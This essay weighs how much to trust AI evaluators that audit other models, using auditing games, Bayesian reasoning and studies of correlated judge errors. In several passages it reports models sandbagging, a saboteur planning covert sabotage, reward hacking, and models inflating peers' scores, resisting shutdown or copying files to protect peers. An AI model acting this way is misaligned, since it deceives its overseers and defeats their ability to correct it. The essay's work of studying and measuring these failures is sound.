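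An evaluator might recognise a test even if nobody tells it that it is being tested. Treutlein and colleagues gave their agent the same settings that Anthropic would use in a real audit, and the researcher who judged the results didn't know which models were which. But test models can have recognisable features. Every AuditBench model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 from a company called Nexus Research, and Sheshadri and colleagues have published these details. An evaluator whose training data included their work could recognise the benchmark immediately. Testers would need new, unpublished models that look like ordinary ones, preferably hidden among real audits, and an evaluator more perceptive than the testers might still notice a difference.

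*Audit tools of the trade* suggests that the evaluator's tools and background material also have to match. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor summaries of 50 conversations with each test model from Petri, an outside codebase, and it did slightly worse overall than with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%). It found some behaviours more often, but it spent time on leads from Petri that it would otherwise have spent finding faults itself. A's record with one set of tools therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do as well with more.

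#### Are planted faults easier to find?

Planted faults may well be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a model intensively on one narrow subject, and this leaves traces inside the model that can help an auditor. One of the AuditBench tools gives the model the opening of a document and lets it continue. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably in part because the tool resembles the training. A natural fault could arise gradually from many kinds of training and leave no such traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that findings from test models can depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. It proposes making test models whose internal activity looks more natural.

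But some planted faults are probably harder to find than natural ones. The people who made the sandbagging models were trying to defeat the auditors, and trained the models to imitate a weaker one. AISI points out that a model that came to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, particularly if it wrote down its reasoning. So nobody knows whether A's record is too flattering, as the objection claims, or not flattering enough.

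A non-expert can partly judge an evaluator by planting faults of graded difficulty and seeing how quickly its performance falls. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor in AuditBench succeeded in 51.3% of its runs on the easiest models, which had learned their faults from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points on these. If A's results had barely changed as the faults became harder to find, that would be some reason to expect it to cope with whatever fault B has. A fall like this one suggests that it would not. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates future models, and recommend testing on many kinds.

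Natural faults would be a better test of evaluators, if someone could establish the answers independently. Kane and colleagues do this on a small scale. They briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, allowing only a small part of its parameters to change. They hypothesise that a model that already has a hidden tendency will pick up the behaviour more readily than one without it. They tested five pairs of small models, with a fault planted in one model of each pair. Their method distinguished the faulty model from its partner, while ten standard ways of provoking a model did not.

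They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model. An earlier large-scale search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let only 5% of the parameters change, the model learned to fabricate results 64% as strongly as it did without that limit. It didn't learn the other two behaviours at all. This is some evidence that a method that works on planted faults can also work on natural ones. But the test covered only a few behaviours, the auditor has to name the suspected behaviour in advance, and failing to find angry outbursts doesn't prove that there are none.

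Evaluators have also found natural faults and oddities that nobody had told them to look for, including several that Anthropic's agents found in Claude Opus 4. These discoveries show that an evaluator can find some natural faults, but not how many it misses. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes beyond planted behaviours and has to score models' reports about themselves against ten reference reports. According to its instructions to the judge, the score measures support by the references, "not independently verified truth about the model". A novice who uses such a score is again counting how many reports agree.

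#### Would the record carry over to a more capable target?

Most published games use models well behind the best ones. AuditBench and the sandbagging game both used Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024. A more capable model could be better at hiding a fault and at noticing that someone is auditing it. One of the saboteurs showed some of this behavior. It correctly refused when a supposed employee pressed it to release another model without permission. But it wrote in its reasoning that it was meant to sabotage Anthropic, and that if this was a test, refusing might win it more freedom to do so later. A saboteur that behaved the same way without writing down its plans would have looked well-behaved in that transcript, and Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train theirs to hide.

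Developers could partly answer this objection by planting faults in copies of B itself, so that the test models are about as capable as B. To test A's claim, they might train some copies to score low deliberately and others to have harmless but odd habits, then give them all to A and C, along with the original, under different names. This trial would not show whether natural sandbagging looks like the planted kind. It would also need to be larger than the games so far, because an evaluator that wrongly accuses one harmless model in ten would still clear 20 out of 20 harmless models about 12% of the time.

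Testing an evaluator takes less work if it reads records instead of questioning models, because testers can plant the errors in the records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used Claude models to corrupt claims in the records of AI research projects and GPT-5.6 models to look for the corrupted claims, so that the same family of models didn't both hide the errors and search for them. It also studied whether people find more errors with an audit agent's help, which matters because the people deciding about B will use A's report alongside whatever else they know.

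The people deciding about B could understand the result of such a trial without understanding sandbagging, because they would only need to count how often A and C were right. But they would have to trust whoever planted the faults and kept the answers secret, and for an unreleased model like B, that would probably be its developer.

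## How much an alarm or an all-clear should change belief

Suppose the people deciding about B trust the results of such a trial, in which A raised an alarm about 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A has now raised an alarm about B. To estimate how likely B is to be dangerous, they need to know what fraction of the models that A raises an alarm about are dangerous. That fraction depends on how common dangerous models are as well as on the two alarm rates, so they can't assume it is 80%.

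A report is evidence for a claim if the report is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. A's alarm has a ratio of 80/10, or 8. Its all-clear has a ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22, which is below 1, so it is evidence against danger. A report with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, however long or well written it is.

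### From a report to a belief

The probability that B is dangerous and A raises an alarm is P(dangerous) × P(alarm | dangerous), where the bar means "given that". The probability that B is safe and A raises an alarm anyway is P(safe) × P(alarm | safe). After an alarm, one of these two things must have happened, so dividing the first by the second gives the new odds that B is dangerous:

P(dangerous | alarm) / P(safe | alarm) = [P(dangerous) / P(safe)] × [P(alarm | dangerous) / P(alarm | safe)].

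In the odds form of Bayes's theorem, the odds after the report are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose that before hearing from A, the people deciding thought B was 5% likely to be dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. An alarm makes the odds 8 to 19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. An all-clear makes them 0.22 to 19, a probability of about 1.2%.

Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models like B, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. A would raise an alarm about 40 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the safe ones, so only 40 of its 135 alarms would be correct. A judges nearly nine models in ten correctly, but most of its alarms are false because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

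The result depends heavily on the 5% starting estimate, and nobody has good statistics for it. Someone who started at 50% would be 89% confident after the same alarm. Testers therefore have good reason to publish how often an evaluator raises alarms about dangerous models and how often it does so about safe ones, not just how often it is right. Readers who disagree about how likely B is to be dangerous can then apply the ratio of those two rates to their own starting odds.

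One kind of report from a real detector can be much stronger evidence than the other. The best method in *Telling FIBS* caught 43% of lies while flagging 2% of honest answers. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 21.5, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.58. If 5% of a model's answers were lies, a flagged answer would be a lie 53% of the time, and an unflagged one would still be a lie 3% of the time. The auditors in the first phase of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* accused half of the sandbagging models and all of the harmless ones. At face value, an accusation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which would make it evidence against sandbagging. The sample of five models is too small to establish this, but it also gives no support for treating such an accusation as evidence of sandbagging.

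### Which report to discount

These calculations assume that A behaves as it did in the trial. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, outside the trial, A clears every model, perhaps because its developer rewarded it for calling models safe. A would then raise an alarm about 64% of dangerous models (80% of 80%) and 8% of safe ones. Both rates are a fifth lower, so their ratio is still 8 and an alarm still raises belief to 30%. But A now clears 36% of dangerous models and 92% of safe ones, so an all-clear lowers belief only to 2.0%.

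If there is a 20% chance that A accuses every model, it would raise an alarm about 84% of dangerous models and 28% of safe ones. An alarm would then be three times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and would raise the belief that a model is dangerous only to about 14%. An all-clear would change belief as much as it did originally.

| Suspicion about A | Belief after an alarm | Belief after an all-clear |
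|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% chance that it clears everything | 30% | 2.0% |
| 20% chance that it accuses everything | 14% | 1.2% |

An alarm from A shows that A does not clear everything it evaluates. A's bias is a reason to discount the alarm only if it is towards raising alarms. A reader who suspects that A is protecting B, because they share a developer or because models tend to be lenient towards other models, should discount an all-clear but not an alarm. A reader should discount an alarm if A's training rewarded it for every fault it reported and did not penalize false reports.

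Bias can be partial. A lenient evaluator might require more evidence before raising an alarm, and so raise alarms about 50% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. Its alarm would raise the belief that a model is dangerous from 5% to 57%, higher than the original A's alarm could, but its all-clear would lower that belief only to 2.6%.

People seem to make at least part of this adjustment without calculating it. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2018) reports an experiment in which an expert recommended one of two actions to someone who could also choose neither, much as a salesperson recommends one of two products. When people were told that the expert gained more from one action, they partly discounted a recommendation for it. People deciding about B, however, may have to guess at any such bias.

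### When the source chooses its words for their effect

So far, A could send only an alarm or an all-clear. A real report runs to a page or more, and A's training may favour whatever wording gets the reader to do a particular thing. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk between a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the sender reports only a broad range in which the truth lies.

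Suppose, for example, that A can measure exactly how dangerous B is on a scale from 0 to 100. A's readers think every level equally likely beforehand and want precautions that match the danger, but A's training has given it a preference for precautions 10 points weaker. If readers believed A's exact numbers, A would do best by reporting 60 when the truth was 70. Once readers realised this, they would add 10 to every number, so A would do better to subtract 20, and so on without end, which means A can't credibly report exact numbers.

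With a bias of 10 points, A can still be believed if it uses only two words, calling any danger below 70 "low" and anything above 70 "high". Readers respond to "low" with precautions of 35, the middle of that range, and to "high" with precautions of 85. If the danger is exactly 70, A would like precautions of 60, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two words. Below 70 it prefers the response to "low", and above 70 the response to "high", so it has no reason to misreport the range. No scale with more words is stable at this bias. A bias of 5 points would allow three words, and with a bias of 25 or more, nothing A said would be informative. As in the earlier examples, the lenient source's alarm is more informative than its all-clear, because "high" narrows the danger to a 30-point range and "low" only to a 70-point range.

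Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the two extreme cases. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium is equivalent to "babbling", in which the messages are unrelated to the truth.

These models assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants and can work out how it will behave, but the people deciding about B know neither about A. Still, the models could be relevant even if A plans nothing, because training that rewards an effect on readers could produce the same wording that planning would.

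### What silence means

Sometimes a source can withhold information but can't lie, because others can check whatever it discloses. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this case and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers in this situation expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Suppose every developer has a checkable safety grade from 1 to 5 for its model and can either publish it or say nothing. A developer with a 5 publishes it, because silence would make its model look average. Readers then know that silent developers have a 4 at best, so those with a 4 gain by publishing too. The same happens at 3 and then at 2, until only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish. So if readers know that B's developer ran A on B and has published nothing, they should raise their belief to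 30%, as they would after an alarm.

This no longer holds if the developer might have nothing to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, so the seller can stay silent about a bad result and hope that buyers assume the test was inconclusive. Suppose readers think it 60% likely that the developer ran A, and know that it would publish only an all-clear. It would stay silent about 88% of dangerous models (the 40% it never tested, plus 80% of the other 60%) and 46% of safe ones. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises belief from 5% to only 9%. If a rule made developers disclose whether they had run A, but not the result, a reader who learned that A had been run and saw no result would raise that belief to 30%.

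Readers have to infer that silence may be bad news. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The people deciding about B will get hardly any feedback, since danger claims seldom leave a track record.

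What an alarm leaves out should also affect how much we believe it. If A accuses B of deliberately failing a test and had access to B's written reasoning, but quotes no passage in which B planned to fail, there probably wasn't a good one. B could still have failed on purpose without writing anything down, but the alarm is weaker than one with a quotation that people can look up.

### Can training empty a report of its value?

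A more radical objection is that a trained model's words are evidence only of its training. The fullest version, in Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), concerns what models say about themselves. Šekrst argues that a report is evidence of a state only if that state helped produce it. Someone who hears a recording of a person saying that it is raining learns nothing about today's weather, even if the speaker was honest and correct at the time.

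Šekrst traced where models get their denials of being conscious. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, but it occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues that developers chose for the later training of another model, OLMo 2. The finished OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 59% of its answers to a plain question, and in 92% when the question included a statement that it had no inner life. When instructed to set its guidelines aside, it claimed to be conscious 76% of the time.

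Developers then refine models by rewarding the answers that people prefer. These people can't see whether a model is conscious, so they would reward denials of consciousness whether they were true or false. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. All the models had 1.4 billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by current standards. Šekrst also accepts that explaining where a sentence came from doesn't prove that no inner state contributed to it.

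*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) describes a "credibility trap". If developers train a model to deny having experiences, to claim them, or to express uncertainty about them, its statements on the subject are suspect. But Petruzella thinks this argument could also discredit statements that people have good reason to trust. Models learned about the Battle of Hastings from human text too, and nobody dismisses what they say about it for that reason, because people can check those statements against the facts.

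The objection does apply to what B says about itself. If the people deciding asked B whether it had failed its tests on purpose, it would presumably say no whether or not it had, so its denial would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found across nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour were mostly descriptions of AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model.

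A's report is about another system, and researchers can measure how training changes reports of that kind. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, had Llama-3-8b act as a shopping assistant that had information on whether a cheap product had the feature the customer wanted. They compared the original model with a version trained to satisfy users. The original model claimed that the product had the feature in 87.5% of cases where it did and 11.8% of cases where it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 7.4. For the trained version, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of 1.4. If a customer started out 50% confident that the product had the feature, a "yes" from the original model would justify raising that to 88%, but a "yes" from the trained version would justify only 59%.

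The model's "no" was at least as strong as evidence after training as before. The original model denied that the product had the feature in 61.9% of cases where the feature was missing and 3.7% of cases where it was present, a ratio of about 17. After training the ratio was about 21, though this is imprecise because the trained model so rarely said no when the feature was present. Much as with the evaluator that clears everything, good news from the model became nearly worthless as evidence, while bad news remained strong evidence. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to different answers, and found that it had become less committed to reporting the facts but no more confused about them.

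*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human preferences rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and so gives a model no incentive to be truthful. That fairly describes what happened to the shopping assistant's "yes", but it is too strong for the assistant as a whole, because customers would have been wise to believe its "no".

### When training makes a report more informative

Training can also make a model's answers depend more on what is true. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions, and rewarded one version only for being right. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, so its answers became better evidence. But its stated confidence was no more likely to be high for a right answer than for a wrong one, so it was useless for telling them apart.

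In another version, the model had to state a confidence q, and its reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty. The penalty was (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. This version was about as accurate as the other, but given one right answer and one wrong one, it was now more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, and 68% of the time on types of question it hadn't trained on.

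If Damani and colleagues had used a logarithmic penalty instead, which also favours honest confidence, a model could sometimes have earned more by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. On a question it had a 50% chance of getting right, answering with honest confidence would have had an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. Giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence would have earned 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) showed on practical datasets that models do learn to exploit their stated confidence under some reward schemes.

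Damani and colleagues knew the right answers, but a trainer may not need to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method in which a model does a task and then writes a separate "confession", which is rewarded only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward it got for the task, even if it admits to cheating. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that the judge of the confessions can be fallible. If a lie would fool the judge half the time, honesty still earns more reward on average as long as the judge recognises an honest confession more than half the time, which should be easy when the model points to what it did wrong.

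One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to cheat by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the model's confessions became almost 100% accurate, even though the same weak judge scored them. The results were worse on a test for sandbagging. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to avoid scoring too high. That motive is the hardest part of A's claim about B to establish.

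Training makes a report informative when a true report earns more reward than a false one, either because the trainer knows the answers or because the truth is easier to support. If the reward doesn't depend on whether the report is true, training makes the report uninformative. A's developer could reward it for correct reports about models with planted faults, as long as the developer also penalized false alarms. The developer couldn't do this for natural tendencies that nobody has identified.

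If testers measured A's likelihood ratio after training, the ratio already reflects the training's effects, so the training alone is no reason to discount A's report again. It is a reason for further doubt only if it might make A behave differently when assessing B than A did in the trial.

### What a 30% belief justifies

A's alarm is evidence that B is dangerous, but it falls well short of proof. Proof has no exact probability threshold, but raising the probability from 5% to 95% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361, and A's alarm has a ratio of 8. If the company announced "B is dangerous" because of this alarm, the statement would probably be false, since 95 out of 135 alarms from A would be false.

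Whether to pause the release depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose that releasing a dangerous B would do $500 million of damage, that a month's pause would cost $20 million, and that testing during the pause would reveal the danger, if there is one, 70% of the time. At a 30% belief that B is dangerous, the pause avoids an expected 0.3 × 0.7 × $500 million, or $105 million, which clearly justifies its cost. The pause breaks even at a belief of 5.7%, so the company would have been right to release B before A's report, when belief stood at 5%. Even a reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that A accuses everything, and whose belief therefore rises only to 14%, should support the pause.

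Being 30% sure that B is dangerous doesn't justify every precaution. If abandoning B would cost $300 million, it would prevent only $150 million in expected damage, so the company would need to be 60% sure that B was dangerous before abandoning it made sense. At 30%, the company can truthfully announce that an evaluator has raised an alarm and that it is delaying B to find out whether the alarm is correct.

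A large enough figure for the damage would justify a pause on almost any evidence. If A's report also supplied that figure, A could stop a release by exaggerating the harm instead of the probability, so the people deciding should get their damage estimate from somebody else. But some of the harms that worry safety researchers are very large. If a dangerous B would do $5 billion of damage, the company should pay for the month of testing even after an all-clear. It would be almost 99% sure that B was safe, but the pause would cost $20 million and avoid an expected $40 million of damage.

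## What agreement between several AI evaluators adds

Further testing of B takes a month, but a second opinion from another AI might take an afternoon. Suppose A had cleared B, and the company had then given the same records to another evaluator, D, which also cleared B. Both evaluators miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly accuse 10% of safe ones. How much D's agreement should reassure the company depends on how often D catches the dangerous models that A misses.

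If A and D make their mistakes independently, D misses 20% of the dangerous models that A misses, so both clear only 4% of dangerous models. Both clear 81% of safe ones. Two all-clears therefore lower a 5% belief that B is dangerous to about 0.26%, compared with 1.2% after one. But the same things may cause both evaluators to miss a dangerous model. If D misses 60% of the dangerous models that A misses, both clear 12% of dangerous models, and two all-clears lower the belief only to about 0.73%.

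The correlation between two evaluators' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the evaluators always go wrong together. If each errs with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the probability that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, this equals 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, which is the 12% above. For safe models p is 0.1, so both evaluators accuse 5.5% of them and both clear 85.5%.

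| Reports about B | Belief if errors are independent | Belief if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 77% | 41% |
| One alarm and one all-clear | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Two all-clears | 0.26% | 0.73% |

One alarm raised the belief that a model is dangerous to 30%. A second alarm from an independent evaluator is strong further evidence, because two independent evaluators would both flag only 1% of safe models. Two evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 would both flag more than five times as many, so the second alarm adds rather little.

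The middle row stays the same because correlation makes disagreement half as likely for dangerous and safe models alike. That row applies to the people who have an alarm from A and an all-clear from C, the developer's own evaluator. If C were as reliable as A, they should put the probability that B is dangerous at 8.6%. On the earlier figures, a month's pause was worthwhile if that probability was above 5.7%, so C's all-clear wouldn't justify cancelling the pause.

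### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking more people is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters who choose between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is more than a half, and that the voters err independently. A majority of them is then more likely to be right than any one voter. The majority's probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, because the share of voters who are right will almost certainly be close to each voter's own probability of being right, which is more than a half.

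AI evaluators don't err independently, so combining mediocre ones is not an easy way to make a reliable one. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of eleven evaluators like A would catch a dangerous model 98.8% of the time, compared with 80% for each alone.

Suppose that one dangerous model in nine has a fault that no current evaluator can recognise, and that each evaluator independently misses 10% of the other dangerous models. Each evaluator then misses 20% of dangerous models overall, and the correlation between any two evaluators is 0.5. A panel of 1,001 evaluators, deciding by majority, would catch practically every fault that they can recognise and none of the rest. If their false alarms were correlated to the same degree, an all-clear from this panel would leave a belief of about 0.6% that the model is dangerous, only slightly below the 0.73% left by two evaluators.

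Evaluators may also be right less than half the time. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the auditor found the planted fault in only 22.2% of runs. If three such auditors erred independently and the company acted only on a majority, it would catch 13% of these models, fewer than with one auditor. If it acted whenever any of the three raised an alarm, it would catch 53% but would also act on many more false alarms.

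Fifty copies of C would probably share C's blind spots, but together they can still find more than one copy would. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many copies of one auditing agent, the success rate on a planted fault rose from 13% to 42%, presumably because the copies had looked in different places.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from several companies ought to help, but less so if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this overlap using answers from more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at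 random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people would choose it too. But agreement also varied with who made the models and how accurate they were. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a company that picked them as independent judges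 would have been badly mistaken and had no way of knowing it.

This study measured how often models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which doesn't give a value of ρ for A and D. On a yes-or-no question, two evaluators that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same models.

In a simulation closer to this problem, from the same study, Kim and colleagues had language models rate job applicants. Each simulated firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been weak applicants, and some firms will have picked the same model, so errors shared by different models can't explain the whole gap. But an applicant rejected by all 20 firms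 would be wrong to count that as 20 independent judgements.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree merely because both are right. An older measure, which they extended, therefore compares how often two models are both right or both wrong (the observed agreement, o) with how often this would happen if they were independent (the expected agreement, e):

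k = (o − e) / (1 − e).

For A and D on dangerous models, e is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. If both miss 12%, then both catch 72%, so o is 0.84 and k is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. When two evaluators are equally accurate, k equals the correlation. CAPA, Goel and colleagues' version, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave each answer.

Goel and colleagues applied their measure of similarity to 130 publicly available models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that shared ownership couldn't explain the similarity. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. Goel and colleagues warn that models' mistakes may become more alike just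 as they become harder for people to find, which is when people will be most inclined to rely on AI evaluators.

Both studies used exam questions to test models that are now old. Neither asked models whether another model was dangerous, so the correlation of 0.5 in the example remains an assumption. Still, given these results, anyone who treats two evaluators as independent needs to justify that, even if different companies made them.

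### Judges that favour their own kind

An evaluator can share misconceptions with its target as well as with other evaluators. If evaluator A and target B share one, A will see nothing wrong when B acts on it.

Goel and colleagues tested this with nine models as judges. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once with answer options and once without. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. This was partly because better models resembled the judges more and also deserved better marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained for all nine judges.

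In the most striking example, the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, above Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, marking them 71% and 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, where the answers were known, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%.

Kim and colleagues describe a mechanism simpler than loyalty that could explain Qwen's behavior. A judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it matches the judge's own, and will mark a right answer wrong if it doesn't. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend using known answers to measure each judge's error on each target model.

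Favouritism in the ordinary sense is preferring work because of who produced it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports a test for this. Anthropic took synthetic transcripts from a small Claude model, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user or escalating the agent's own permissions. It asked larger Claude models to score how safe the behaviour was, telling them either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another developer's model had. Any difference in the scores had to come from what the models were told about the transcript's source.

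Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so noticeably in three of four variants of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

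These small numbers are good evidence that the label alone doesn't sway Anthropic's better judges much. But the test can't detect misconceptions the judges share with the target, because those affect the score under either label. It also didn't cover what happens when a judge recognises its own style, since Anthropic deliberately used transcripts from a model that was not among the judges.

### One family examining itself

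In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi relays a complaint from the forecaster Peter Wildeford that Claude models have done much of the testing of new Claude models. Wildeford also objected that Anthropic, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the tools for its own evaluation. If all the evaluators come from one family, their agreement may show only that models in that family judge alike.

Anthropic replies that its results held when it changed the evaluator. Anthropic previously used an older Claude model with weakened safeguards as the investigator, partly to stop models from grading their own work generously. Mythos Preview proved far better at provoking worrying behaviour, so Anthropic ran the automated audit of Mythos Preview twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. Some details differed, but the trends were the same. No measure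 showed Mythos Preview doing significantly worse than an earlier model under one investigator and significantly better than that model under the other. Anthropic saw no sign that either investigator favoured itself, and the two investigators in the later audit of Opus 4.8 also generally agreed.

This answers the suspicion that Mythos Preview was biased toward itself in particular, because Opus 4.6 would not have shared that bias. It does little to address the objection that both are Claude models. If similar training had given them the same blind spot, the two audits would agree and both be wrong. The test is also quite lenient, since a measure could go from "significantly better" to "no clear difference" without counting against the result.

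The complaint is weaker against comparisons between Claude models. If Claude judges overrate every Claude model by the same amount, the finding that a new model behaves better than its predecessor still holds. Anthropic states many of its conclusions as comparisons of this kind. They are less useful to a reader who wants to know whether the new model is safe, or safer than a competitor's.

The same system card shows where a judge from outside the model family would be most useful. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for sandbagging and refusals in 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher reviewed the 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts that Sonnet scored as most suspicious, and found one with behaviour related to sandbagging, in which Mythos Preview cheated on a task and then chose a less accurate result to avoid looking suspicious. This review could correct Sonnet's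 false alarms, but it couldn't find cases Sonnet had missed. Another developer's model could have looked for those in the transcripts the researcher didn't review.

### Models that protect other models

An evaluator might see a fault and still not report it. In 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a study of what they call peer-preservation, in which a model acts to stop another model from being shut down. They gave models office tasks, such as grading another AI agent's work, where doing the job properly would lead to that agent's shutdown. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song says that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer. The models learned about their relationship with the peer from documents they found during the task.

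*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that the tests covered GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers recorded four kinds of misconduct: inflating the peer's scores, interfering with the shutdown, behaving properly only when apparently monitored, and copying the peer's files to safety. They also varied whether the record of past collaboration was good, mixed or bad, to see whether the relationship mattered.

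Every model did at least one of these things. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with the shutdown in up to 95% of trials and copied the files in up to 97% when the peer was trusted. Rates were much lower, but not zero, for peers with a bad record. GPT-5.2 inflated scores and interfered with shutdowns at moderate rates and never copied files. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. Having a peer also affected how models treated themselves. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with its own shutdown 2.3% of the time when alone and nearly always when it had a peer. Dietrich points out that an open refusal, unlike an inflated score, at least lets people reconsider their instructions.

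A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It mostly confirmed that models protected peers more when the relationship was good, but the sizes of the effects were less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team couldn't reproduce its own Gemini 3 Flash figures either when it reran the model with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model. The most dramatic rates are therefore best read as describing how some versions of some models behaved in early 2026.

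The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI. So the behaviour doesn't seem to be loyalty among machines, and may be closer to an examiner's reluctance to fail a student. This eases the worry about a conspiracy, but evaluators with that reluctance would still pass AIs that should fail.

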